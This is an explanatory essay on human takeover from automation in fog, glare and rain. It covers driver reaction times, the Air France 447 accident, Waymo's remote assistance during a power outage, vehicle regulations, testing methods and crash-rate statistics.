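People sometimes have better information than the machine. Mud on a bumper radar doesn't affect a driver's eyes, and a driver facing low sun can lower the visor. Someone who sees other cars up to their axles in water knows roughly how deep it is.

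Fog limits a driver's sight much as it limits a camera's, because eyes and cameras use the same light. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* notes that bad weather can affect drivers and weaken the system's ability to recognise its surroundings. Suppose a car travelling at 25 m/s in fog, with a visibility of 50 m, asks the driver to take over, and the driver needs four seconds to do so. The car travels 100 m in that time, twice as far as the driver could see when the request came. If the car has radar, it may have more information about the road ahead than the driver does.

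Airline pilots flying through cloud at night see nothing useful outside, so they depend on their instruments, including the ones whose failure may have caused the autopilot to disconnect. A remote operator of a driverless car sees through the car's cameras, so glare that hides a pedestrian from the software can also hide them from the operator.

### How long drivers take

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on drivers taking over from automation. It defines takeover time as the interval between the takeover request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one analysis it cites, covering 520 cases, the mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but individual studies' means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The distribution usually has a long tail of slow drivers, so a warning long enough for the average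 driver can be far too short for others.

Researchers often give distracted drivers seven seconds to take control. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers still have a poor grasp of the situation after that time. The warning times recommended in the studies they compare range from 5 to 15 seconds. The average is 8.65 seconds, which allows 2.65 seconds for the takeover and a 6-second buffer.

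A car at 30 m/s travels 260 m in 8.65 seconds. If fog prevents it from detecting a stopped vehicle more than 100 m ahead, it can't give the driver 8.65 seconds' warning after detecting one. It has to warn the driver about the fog, or slow to about 42 km/h, so that 100 m takes 8.65 seconds to cover.

Most of these figures come from simulators. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) warns that its reaction times may be shorter than real-world ones, because takeovers were frequent and some participants could roughly predict them. However, Liang and colleagues calculate a mean of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. Drivers in such tests may well have been watching the road already, in which case their times would be a poor guide to how quickly someone watching a film would react.

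Cars can also give far less warning than the experiments do. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations that their lane steering could not handle. On average, one car's takeover request came 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other's came 0.47 seconds before. Hardly anyone could respond in that time unless they were already watching the road, and a system that fails silently gives no warning.

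### Touching the wheel and understanding the road

Drivers can put a hand on the wheel or press a button with a practised movement that barely depends on the traffic, but they need several glances, ahead and in the mirrors, to understand the scene. Judging another car's speed takes more than one look because the driver has to compare the car's position at different moments.

In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, Peng, Chen and Chen (2022) measured the two stages separately. In a simulator, 30 drivers watched videos while their car followed another at 80 km/h. When they heard "Please Takeover", they pressed a button and then drove. Each driver did this 18 times, with the car ahead braking hard, braking moderately or keeping its speed.

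| Car ahead | Request to button | Button to first steering or pedal input |
|---|---|---|
| Kept its speed | 3.1 s | 5.3 s |
| Braked at 2 m/s² | 3.1 s | 3.7 s |
| Braked at 4 m/s² | 3.1 s | 2.7 s |

The drivers pressed the button equally fast regardless of urgency, which suggests that they pressed it before assessing the danger. The delay between the press and their first action includes more than the time needed to understand the scene, since drivers had no need to hurry when the car ahead kept its speed. But even when the car ahead braked hard, they took 2.7 seconds after the press to act. Each extra second raised the odds of a close call, defined as coming within 1.5 seconds of a collision, by 24%. A system that treats a button press as proof of control therefore hands over control several seconds too early.

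Half of these drives took place in fog with 140 m visibility, which had no significant effect on the drivers' times or the risk. However, the car ahead was only 44 to 89 m away when the request came, so drivers could still see it and its brake lights. Peng and colleagues did not test denser fog, and they say earlier fog experiments produced conflicting results.

In *Highly automated driving*, Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) gave 118 drivers a harder task. Each read a text on a side screen for about six minutes while a simulated car drove itself at 110 km/h. The car ahead then changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle eight seconds away, and the system asked the driver to take over. Two faster cars were approaching in the left lane, and the first entered the driver's blind spot three seconds after the request. The text had stopped two seconds before the request, so the driver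 had at most five seconds to find that car in the mirror and judge its speed. In an earlier study with a similar scenario, 59% of drivers hit another vehicle.

A quick driver could have stopped in time by braking alone. A car travelling at 110 km/h covers 244 m in eight seconds. A driver who brakes at 7 m/s² after 2.7 seconds stops with more than 90 m to spare, but one who takes seven seconds, the average total time in the experiment by Peng and colleagues, hits the stationary vehicle at about 80 km/h.

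Schnebelen and colleagues also tested the drivers' mental abilities. Drivers with better spatial memory, better hand-eye coordination and a higher annual mileage were more likely to avoid a collision, and a model built on such measures predicted 71% of the outcomes. Drivers who were better at suppressing distractions did worse, possibly because they had concentrated harder on the text. Carmakers can't choose their customers by ability, so they have to design for drivers who score badly on these tests.

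### Air France flight 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 1 June 2009. The captain was resting, and two trained co-pilots were flying through the top of a cloud layer at 35,000 feet. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) concludes that ice crystals probably blocked the pitot tubes. The fault that led to the handover to the crew lasted about a minute.

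The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the autopilot and automatic thrust switched off. The flight computers also switched from normal law, which prevents the pilots from stalling the aircraft, to alternate law, which lacks that protection. The co-pilot in the right seat took the controls and pulled the nose up to 11° within ten seconds. Normal pitch in cruise had been about 2.5°.

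The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other co-pilot said they had lost the speed readings, so the crew knew part of what was wrong. But neither co-pilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the disconnection. The flying co-pilot applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, stalled and fell, hitting the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection and killing everyone on board.

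The computers had correctly detected the original problem, using a check designed to recognise when several pitot tubes are blocked, but the crew saw only the consequences of that detection.

| What the computers registered | What the crew received |
|---|---|
| Several measured speeds had dropped suddenly | Disconnection warnings, but no message that the speeds were unreliable |
| The stall protection was unavailable | A message about alternate law, with a maximum speed to respect but no minimum |
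| The angle of attack was too high | A spoken stall warning, with no specific visual display to confirm it |
| Measured speed had fallen below 60 knots, so the software rejected the angle of attack | Silence, as if the stall had ended |

The stall warning was especially misleading. When the aircraft was deep in the stall, lowering the nose could bring the measured speed back above 60 knots and restart the warning, and pulling the nose up again could silence it. BEA found that the co-pilot responded to the returning warning with a nose-up input at least twice.

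Other signals added to the confusion. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The flight director, a pair of bars that show pilots where to point the nose, disappeared and came back several times. Four seconds before the stall warning, it returned with a target climb rate of 1,400 feet per minute. BEA suggests that the co-pilot may have followed it and may have feared flying too fast.

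The co-pilots' handling was a cause of the accident, but the problem went beyond these two pilots. BEA studied earlier cases of lost airspeed in cruise, and none of those crews had carried out the emergency manoeuvre for it either. Nearly all the crews who heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant. The co-pilots of flight 447 had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator, but not at high altitude or with the stream of messages that appeared in the real event.

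A clear message that the airspeed was unreliable might have prompted the crew to hold the normal pitch and set the thrust. Avoiding the handover would be even better. Airbus's newer software, which holds level flight even without air data, would have given the crew time to work out what had failed.

### Remote help

A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so it may request help from someone elsewhere. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) explains that Waymo's "fleet response" agents answer questions from the car. An agent might confirm that a junction is clear or that a lane is closed. The car still steers and brakes itself, and it can stop for a pedestrian the agent has missed.

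In direct remote control, the delay in the radio link adds to the car's stopping distance. Suppose the video takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, the operator takes one second to react and the command takes 0.1 seconds to return. A car at 14 m/s would travel 18 m before it started to brake. With onboard software that reacts in 0.5 seconds, it would travel 7 m. At walking pace, the link's 0.3 seconds add only about half a metre, so direct control can be a reasonable way to move a stuck car. Waymo's staff did this in the Atlanta and San Francisco floods.

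Delay is harder to handle in the air. A picture relayed by a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 km up, travels at least 72,000 km from drone to operator, and the command travels as far back. The round trip takes about 0.48 seconds at the speed of light. A drone rolling at 10° per second tilts almost 5° further before a correction based on that picture arrives. The operator sees no response at first, corrects more strongly and then has to undo the excess. It is safer to send the drone a goal, such as a height to hold or a place to land, and leave the fast corrections to its autopilot.

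The link to a remote operator can also fail for the same reason as the machine's perception. Heavy rain weakens high-frequency satellite signals as well as lidar, and a jammer may block a drone's control link along with its satellite positioning. A power cut can shut down traffic lights, then mobile phone masts once their batteries run down. A vehicle therefore needs a safe response that it can carry out without remote help.

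### Many cars asking at once

Human help can be slow even when the link works, because the agents can be overloaded. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the day of the San Francisco power cut in December 2025. A car sometimes sends a request for an agent to confirm that it is safe to cross one. The outage caused a spike in these requests, and the resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion.

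A fleet's agents can be overwhelmed suddenly. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and ten agents, and each request takes one minute to answer. If each car requests help once every two hours, the agents get fewer than seven requests a minute and can handle ten. If a power cut makes each car request help after every ten minutes of driving, the fleet needs about 73 agents to avoid a queue. With ten, the queue grows until each car waits about 69 minutes for an agent, and only about 100 of the 800 cars are driving at any moment.

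If the cars in this example requested confirmation only once every 100 minutes, ten agents could cope again. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It now aims to reduce these requests by giving the cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks. The figure of 7,000 crossings doesn't show how many of those checks prevented a mistake.

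Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. This is fair for the individual car, since it is sensible for a car to request help when it is unsure. But the company had chosen both when cars would request help and how many people would be available to respond, and there were no longer enough people for the number of requests.

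Some robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff may have to free particular cars before others, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Responding to a car's request for help won't free it if another stuck car is blocking it. A fleet needs somebody who can see the whole queue and stop new trips early. Waymo paused its service and brought its cars back to their depots in waves, but only as the outage persisted.

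### Designing the handover

Early, graded warnings give people more time to get ready to take control. A car approaching forecast fog could first tell the driver about it, then ask the driver to watch the road, and finally ask the driver to take over. But Liang and colleagues note that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The first warning should therefore give a reason the driver can check, such as "fog in 2 km". Important warnings should also be both audible and visible. Flight 447's stall warning had no dedicated visual display, and Tesla removed the chime from its degraded-perception alert.

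Designers also have to decide what a warning should contain. Dou et al. tested 48 drivers in a simulator in clear air, light fog and dense fog. Warnings that pointed out the hazard improved drivers' awareness and helped them decide for themselves. Warnings that told them what to do produced better takeovers in poor visibility, but might make drivers complacent. An instruction such as "move left" also depends on the system's state estimate, which may be wrong when perception has failed. "Brake" is usually a safer instruction because it relies on less information.

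A continuous display of the system's confidence could keep drivers informed before any takeover request. In a simulator study in *Automation Transparency*, showing the system's uncertainty helped drivers match their trust to its reliability, and they changed their behaviour as the uncertainty changed. Such a display is useful only if the confidence is calibrated. In a silent failure, it would show high confidence and encourage the driver to look away.

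Displays of detected objects carry a similar risk. *VR Human-Centric Winter Lane Detection* describes a fog experiment by Wintersberger and colleagues in which a windscreen display marked road users whom the driver couldn't see. The display improved drivers' trust and their understanding of the car's manoeuvres. This is good if the display is complete, but a pedestrian missing from the state estimate would also be missing from the windscreen, and drivers might assume that nobody was there.

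With shared control, the machine gradually reduces its steering and braking while the person takes over. This could help in the first seconds of a takeover. According to *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), drivers' mental state is changing quickly then and the risk is higher. Shared control suits a driver who is slow to respond while the car still perceives the road well. If the car's perception is wrong, shared control can make the person fight the machine, as the crews of the two 737 MAX aircraft did. The person must be able to override the machine easily.

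The fourth design keeps the vehicle in a safe state until the person shows they are ready to take over. The car slows down, keeps its lane and gives up control only when the driver has looked at the road and is steering steadily. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* used a simulated car whose drivers were allowed to sleep. The car raised the seat, repeated its request with increasing urgency over 30 seconds and then came to a standstill if the driver did not take over. UN Regulation 157, by comparison, normally gives drivers at least ten seconds before the car starts to stop by itself.

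Holding a safe state is the best default because it doesn't depend on the driver responding quickly. However, the car must still perceive enough to keep its lane while the driver responds. A car that relies entirely on cameras can't do this once it loses them, so it should start slowing down and warning the driver when visibility begins to fall.

### The case for human supervision

Defenders of supervision as a safety layer can point out that accident reports concentrate on its failures. When a driver brakes in time, there is usually no investigation. Earlier crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise stayed close to their flight paths, even though they hadn't carried out the emergency manoeuvre. On the A321 from Bilbao in 2014, the computers had rejected the only correct vane. The crew and technicians on the ground worked out which units to switch off, which no automatic rule on that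 aircraft would have done.

Human supervision makes a driver-assistance system safer, but it helps less when the same conditions impair both the system and the driver. As a rough illustration, suppose the system makes a dangerous error every 10,000 km and an attentive driver catches 99% of them. One error then gets through every million kilometres. Now suppose that 20% of the errors happen in fog or glare that also hides the danger from the driver, who catches only half of those. The driver then misses about 11% of all errors (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01), and one gets through roughly every 93,000 km. Supervision now makes the system about nine times safer instead of a hundred times safer.

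The same calculation assumes a driver who keeps paying attention. Uber's operator in Tempe did not. When a system rarely fails, people have little reason to keep watching it and get little practice at taking over. Supervision worked on the A321 because the captain could hold the aircraft level for most of an hour while others looked for the cause, but a driver with half a second before the car leaves its lane has no time to get help.

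## What the rules require and what tests can show

The law partly settles when a car should slow down, stop or call its driver. Regulators can easily set a minimum distance at which a car must detect a vehicle ahead, because an inspector can measure that distance on a track. It's much harder to set a limit on how often a system may fail to detect that its perception is degraded, and none of the road rules below sets one.

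| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 (motorway driving with a driver on call) | In force | Numbers for speed, range and time, but an argument for bad weather |
| UN Regulation 185 (automated driving in general) | Draft | A safety argument |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 (driverless vehicles) | In force | Mostly a safety argument |
| US federal law | Recalls and crash reports in force, no approval before sale | Action after a defect appears |
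| California's permit rules | In force | Disclosure and certification by the company |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, with full implementation planned for 2027 | Comparison with a careful and competent driver |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Published, applies to new models from July 2027 | The UN approach with more detailed provisions |

### A top speed for each detection range

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that drive themselves on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It took effect in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h and now covers speeds up to 130 km/h. The manufacturer must declare a detection range, the distance at which the system reliably recognises a target even after its sensors have aged. Inspectors check this range on a track, and the range limits the car's top speed.

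| Top speed | Minimum detection range | Braking distance at 5 m/s² | Time left to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 28 m | 1.1 s |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 49 m | 0.5 s |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 77 m | 0.5 s |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 130 m | 0.5 s |

The first two columns come from the regulation, and the other two follow from the stopping rule. Above 60 km/h, the regulation therefore matches the earlier example of a car with a half-second reaction time.

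On the road, the system must lower its top speed if fog shortens the real detection range or ice lengthens the braking distance. It must also check itself continuously. The regulation's example is confirming, after each start, that the system has detected at least one object at or beyond the declared range. This check would expose a covered sensor, but detecting a truck at 150 m in clear air is little evidence that the system can detect a dark car in fog an hour later.

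The manufacturer decides how the system recognises that its detection range has shrunk, and describes the method for inspectors to assess. The regulation sets no minimum visibility and no maximum rate at which the system may fail to detect degradation. It defines the speed limit exactly, but that limit depends on the system's estimate of its detection range, for which the regulation sets no accuracy requirement.

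Bad weather counts as an "unplanned event", so the system must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects it. The request must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a stopping manoeuvre, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the request, and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s². The car may begin the manoeuvre at once after a severe failure, but losing one sensor counts as severe only if something else also makes the system unsafe.

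The car may slow down during those ten seconds, and in fog it has to. Suppose it enters a fog bank at 130 km/h and its detection range drops to 50 m, which the regulation accepts only up to 70 km/h. At 5 m/s², the hardest braking that doesn't count as an emergency manoeuvre, the car needs 3.3 seconds and 93 m to slow to 70 km/h. Until then, it can't stop within the distance it perceives. Only a warning from a forecast or from vehicles ahead would let it slow down before it reaches the fog.

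### Rules that ask for a safety argument

The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 requires a driverless vehicle to recognise conditions that include rain, snow, fog, light level, time of day and lane markings. The vehicle must also diagnose its own faults. It must anticipate leaving its operational design domain and stop in a minimal risk condition when it reaches the boundary. But the manufacturer sets that boundary, so one company could choose a minimum visibility of 100 m and another 30 m, if each can show that its vehicle is safe at the visibility it chose.

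The manufacturer also sets the criteria for acceptable risk. A footnote gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative figure. This figure covers all conditions together, so a vehicle that is dangerous in fog could still meet it if it rarely drove in fog.

After a crash, the vehicle must aim to stop and reach a minimal risk condition, and it may not resume normal operation until someone or something confirms that it is in a safe state. I doubt this rule would clearly have prevented the Cruise dragging, because the car was pulling over, which is itself a way of reaching a minimal risk condition. Under the regulation, the system's own self-check also counts as confirmation, and that check can share the error that caused the problem.

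Europe has so far allowed only small numbers of driverless vehicles, up to 1,500 registrations a year for each type. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step toward lifting that limit for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h. It includes a rare provision for false alarms, which lets a car continue driving if a position error makes it seem to leave its domain and it then confirms that it is still inside.

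UN Regulation 185 would cover automated driving much more widely, but it is not yet law. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted it in June 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to member countries on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The forum also approved a parallel text for countries such as the United States, which do not use UN type approval. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country decides whether to put the parallel text into national law.

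Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe both texts as relying more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The draft sets out when a car must reach a safe state but not how. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal to explain that the car should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, and that how it gets there depends on the situation. SAE, the engineering association, proposed in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) to clarify that a car leaving its domain must aim for a safe location, whether or not it has a human who can take over.

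Regulators have good reasons to prefer a safety argument to a fixed number. A required visibility of 100 m might be far too strict for a car with good radar and too lax for one without, and companies tend to design for the test they must pass. But an inspector can judge only the hazards that the manufacturer has thought of or that the inspector adds. Boeing and Airbus both submitted detailed safety assessments that missed what later went wrong with angle-of-attack data. Regulation 157 combines the two approaches, and I think that is the better model. A measured limit on missed degradation would improve it.

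### The United States, Britain and China

The United States doesn't approve driverless cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and require a recall afterwards. NHTSA issued one of these standards, on automatic emergency braking, in 2024 with a deadline of September 2029. It requires a car to detect when sensor obstruction alone has degraded the system and to warn the driver. But its braking tests exclude rain, fog and driving towards a low sun, so a car can pass without showing that it brakes in any of the conditions at issue in the Tesla investigation.

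The "Stay in Your Lane Act," which has not become law, would prohibit self-driving systems from operating outside the conditions they were designed for. Senators Edward J. Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in December 2025 (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

Since 2018, California has gone further by requiring any company that wants to deploy driverless cars there to name the common conditions, such as fog, snow or wet roads, in which the cars can't drive reliably. The company must also certify that the cars can't drive themselves outside their declared domain. Meeting that requirement depends on the cars' ability to recognise the domain's boundary. From July 2026, a newer state law, AB 1777, lets emergency officials send a company a message marking off an area, such as a flooded street. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

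In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes cars approved under UN Regulation 157. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will add a broader system whose safety standard is based on careful and competent human drivers. Such drivers slow down in fog, but they also crash in it, so someone still has to decide what a careful driver would achieve at each level of visibility.

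China published its mandatory standard on 30 July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it applies to new models from 1 July 2027 and to all models a year later. If the driver of a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must carry out a stopping manoeuvre and be able to change lanes to do so.

### Drones and machine learning in aviation

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight, generally below 400 feet (about 120 m). A final rule may differ from the details given here. Manufacturers would declare that a drone meets industry standards accepted by the FAA, instead of going through the full certification that an airliner needs.

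The proposal deals with hidden aircraft partly by having them broadcast their positions. A drone would have to give way to any aircraft that does. It would also have to detect aircraft that don't broadcast, but only around busy airports and over the most crowded areas. This is a practical way to handle haze and cloud, but it shifts some of the risk to pilots without transmitters.

EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning, which isn't legally binding, covers systems that assist or work with a crew. The applicant must define the operating conditions of the learned component, show that the training data represent those conditions, and monitor in flight whether the inputs still fall within them. In November 2025 EASA began consultation on its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI. Neither document provides an integrity figure that an engineer could apply to any neural network, for the reasons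 given in the section on silent failure.

### How engineers test a whole vehicle

| Test | Main strength | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fog or rain chamber | Engineers can repeat the same weather | Short distances and artificial droplets |
| Closed track | A real car moves at real speed | Few runs and few conditions |
| Fault injection | Engineers know exactly what is wrong and when | It covers only faults they have imagined |
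| Simulation | Millions of combinations at low cost | It includes only effects that someone modelled |
| Road trials | Real weather and real traffic | Dangerous combinations are rare |

A fog chamber can match one property of real fog while getting another wrong. Suppose engineers want to reproduce a pedestrian 50 m away at a visibility of 100 m, where fog leaves 5% of a lidar's energy, but their chamber is only 30 m long. They can place a dummy at 30 m and thicken the fog until visibility falls to 60 m, which also leaves 5%. Because the dummy is closer, its echo is 2.8 times as strong as the pedestrian's would be. The fog near the sensor is 1.7 times as dense, so its false echoes are also stronger, but by a smaller factor. The dummy is therefore easier to detect than the pedestrian would be on the road. Chamber walls also reflect radar waves, and spray nozzles may produce droplets of a different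 size from those in natural fog.

*ADAS Reliability against Weather Conditions* notes that emergency braking tests require several hundred metres, which typical test chambers don't have. The researchers instead waited to test in natural rain and snow, and compared the results with those from bright days.

In 2021 the American Automobile Association (AAA) used a different shortcut, a water jet fixed to the roof of each test car that sprayed the windscreen in front of the camera. *Seeing in the rain* (Grant, 2022) reports that the cars hit a stationary dummy vehicle in 33% of runs at 56 km/h, and that lane keeping failed in 69% of runs at 72 km/h. No car warned that its performance had suffered. Real rain might have been worse, because the jet left the air ahead clear, but the jet may also have put more water on the glass than most rain does. The missing warnings are the most important result,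 because the systems failed silently regardless of how realistic the spray was.

In fault injection, engineers corrupt the data on purpose. They might freeze a camera image, delay a lidar scan by 0.1 seconds or make the car's satellite-navigation position drift sideways by 1 m per second. They then measure whether the system notices, how long it takes and what the car does. Grant reports that the robotaxi company Zoox simulates degraded sensors this way and also runs chamber and wind tunnel tests. *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues, 2025) is a study of degraded driver-assistance sensors done for NHTSA.

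There are too many rare combinations of conditions to test them all physically. Five kinds of weather, four light levels, six sensor faults, ten traffic situations and three speeds make 3,600 combinations. Ten runs of each, at ten minutes a run, would take 6,000 hours on a track. A simulator can run them all, but it can't reveal effects it doesn't model, such as the effects of fog on radar in *FogDrive*.

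### The US field tests in glare, rain and snow

Boyapati, Eddy and Seitz tested driver assistance on a closed track for the US Federal Highway Administration and reported the results in *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather Phase 3*. In June 2020 they drove two production cars at 45 mph (72 km/h) through imitation roadworks. In one test, rows of barrels 9 m apart guided the car across a solid line into the next lane. In the other, painted lines closed the lane. Water trucks wetted the road, and lamps produced glare at night. The table shows how often each car changed lanes as intended.

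| Conditions | Barrels, car A | Barrels, car B | Painted lines, car A | Painted lines, car B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 0 of 8 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Wet, day, sun glare | 0 of 9 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 9, but slightly over the left line |
| Wet, night, lamp glare | 0 of 10 | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Crosswind, day | 0 of 10 | 10 of 11 | – | – |

Car A never detected the barrels, so its problem was clearly not the weather. In the crosswind runs, it did not alert the driver before steering towards the barrels.

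Car B did better with barrels on a wet road in daylight than on a dry one, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in six. The drop from 8 of 10 by day to 0 of 9 at night is far too large to be chance. The car detected the barrels in every night run but failed to follow them. With painted lines, it did best at night, so a single score for "wet, night, glare" would average its complete failure with barrels and its complete success with lines.

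These tests can't show how cars cope with a low sun, because the sun was always at least 15 degrees above the horizon and the glare came off the wet road. They also covered only two models, both now more than six years old. Boyapati and colleagues did not intend the tests as a safety rating.

In the winter tests of early 2021, snow with tyre ruts often prevented a production car with eight cameras and a radar from finding its lane. A prototype with lidar and a detailed map kept to its lane, but sometimes lost track of its own position in other manoeuvres. This supports using different kinds of sensor, though the two cars also had different software. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Field Test of Automated Vehicles in Adverse Weather* (2022) reports that in an earlier set of track tests with five vehicles, rain and ice also affected systems with radar and cameras, but less consistently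 than they affected a camera-only system.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a car meets a pedestrian in fog 1,000 times and never fails to respond. Its failure rate may still not be zero. If the chance of failure in each encounter is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of 1,000 successes in a row is (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

A record of 1,000 encounters without a failure rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit after n encounters without a failure is roughly 3/n, where 3 approximates ln 20. With one failure in 1,000 encounters, the limit rises to about 0.47%.

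Even a 0.3% failure rate can produce frequent failures in a large fleet. Suppose a car averages one such encounter per 10,000 km of total driving. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, each covering 300 km a day, would have 90 encounters a day and about one failure every four days. A test fleet of 20 cars, each also covering 300 km a day, would need more than four and a half years to collect 1,000 encounters.

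The weakest assumption is that the encounters are independent. If all 1,000 took place on 20 foggy mornings in one city, and whether the car copes depends mainly on the type of fog, the record is closer to 20 trials than to 1,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 14%. A major software update weakens the evidence further.

The same arithmetic applies to the European footnote. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle causes fewer than one death per 10 million hours, a company would need 30 million hours of driving without a death. The fleet of 3,000 vehicles, each running ten hours a day, would take 1,000 days to reach that total. Road mileage alone therefore can't justify a first launch, which is the strongest argument for a safety case that combines several kinds of evidence.

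### Crash rates that hide the weather

Under NHTSA's crash reporting order, in place since 2021, companies must record the weather at the time of a crash. Readers of the published reports can therefore separate crashes in fog from crashes in sunshine, but they can't calculate a crash rate for either because the reports don't show how far the cars drove in each. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage by city, but those figures don't show how many miles were driven in each kind of weather.

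Without this information, an average can point the wrong way. The figures below are invented.

| | Robotaxis | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million km in clear weather | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Crashes per million km in fog | 20 | 10 |
| Share of distance driven in fog | 0.1% | 3% |
| Average crashes per million km | 1.02 | 1.17 |

The robotaxis are worse in both kinds of weather but have the better average because they rarely drive in fog. The average doesn't show that the cars can handle fog, which matters when the company widens its operating domain.

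Crash totals also depend on which crashes are counted. Markey and Blumenthal have asked NHTSA whether it has examined Tesla's statistics, which count a crash only if driver assistance was active within five seconds before it. NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If a car hands control to the driver in glare and the driver crashes seven seconds later, the crash counts only under NHTSA's rule. Markey has also proposed the AV Safety Data Act, which would make companies report their mileage and unplanned stops. That would be a clear improvement, but total mileage without weather data would not solve the problem in the table.

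Researchers studying driver assistance can partly do without mileage data by comparing crashes that a system should prevent with crashes it can't affect. Suppose that in fog, cars without automatic braking hit the car ahead 60 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. If the figure for cars with automatic braking was 30 per 100, the system appears to halve such crashes in fog, however far either group drove. PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US government, has used this method in earlier studies. Its *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) examines how performance varies with the driver, the road and environmental conditions. The method works less well for robotaxis, because there are few of them and even fewer robotaxi crashes in fog.

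A useful public report would divide all its figures by visibility, rain rate, snow, light and the angle of the sun, and by software version. For each condition it would give:

- the distance driven and the number of encounters that required a response
- the number of late or missed responses, including those that caused no crash
- how often the system flagged degraded perception, how many flags were false, and how many real cases engineers found only afterwards
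- how often the car slowed, stopped or called for help, and where it stopped
- crashes by severity, with human crash rates in the same conditions.

One entry might cover 1,200 encounters with pedestrians at a visibility of 50 to 100 m, with three missed responses. The miss rate would be 0.25%, with an upper limit of about 0.65% at 95% confidence.

The weather data should come from weather stations or other independent instruments, not only from the cars. If a car fails to detect fog, it will record those kilometres as clear weather, and its worst failures will be attributed to clear weather instead of fog.
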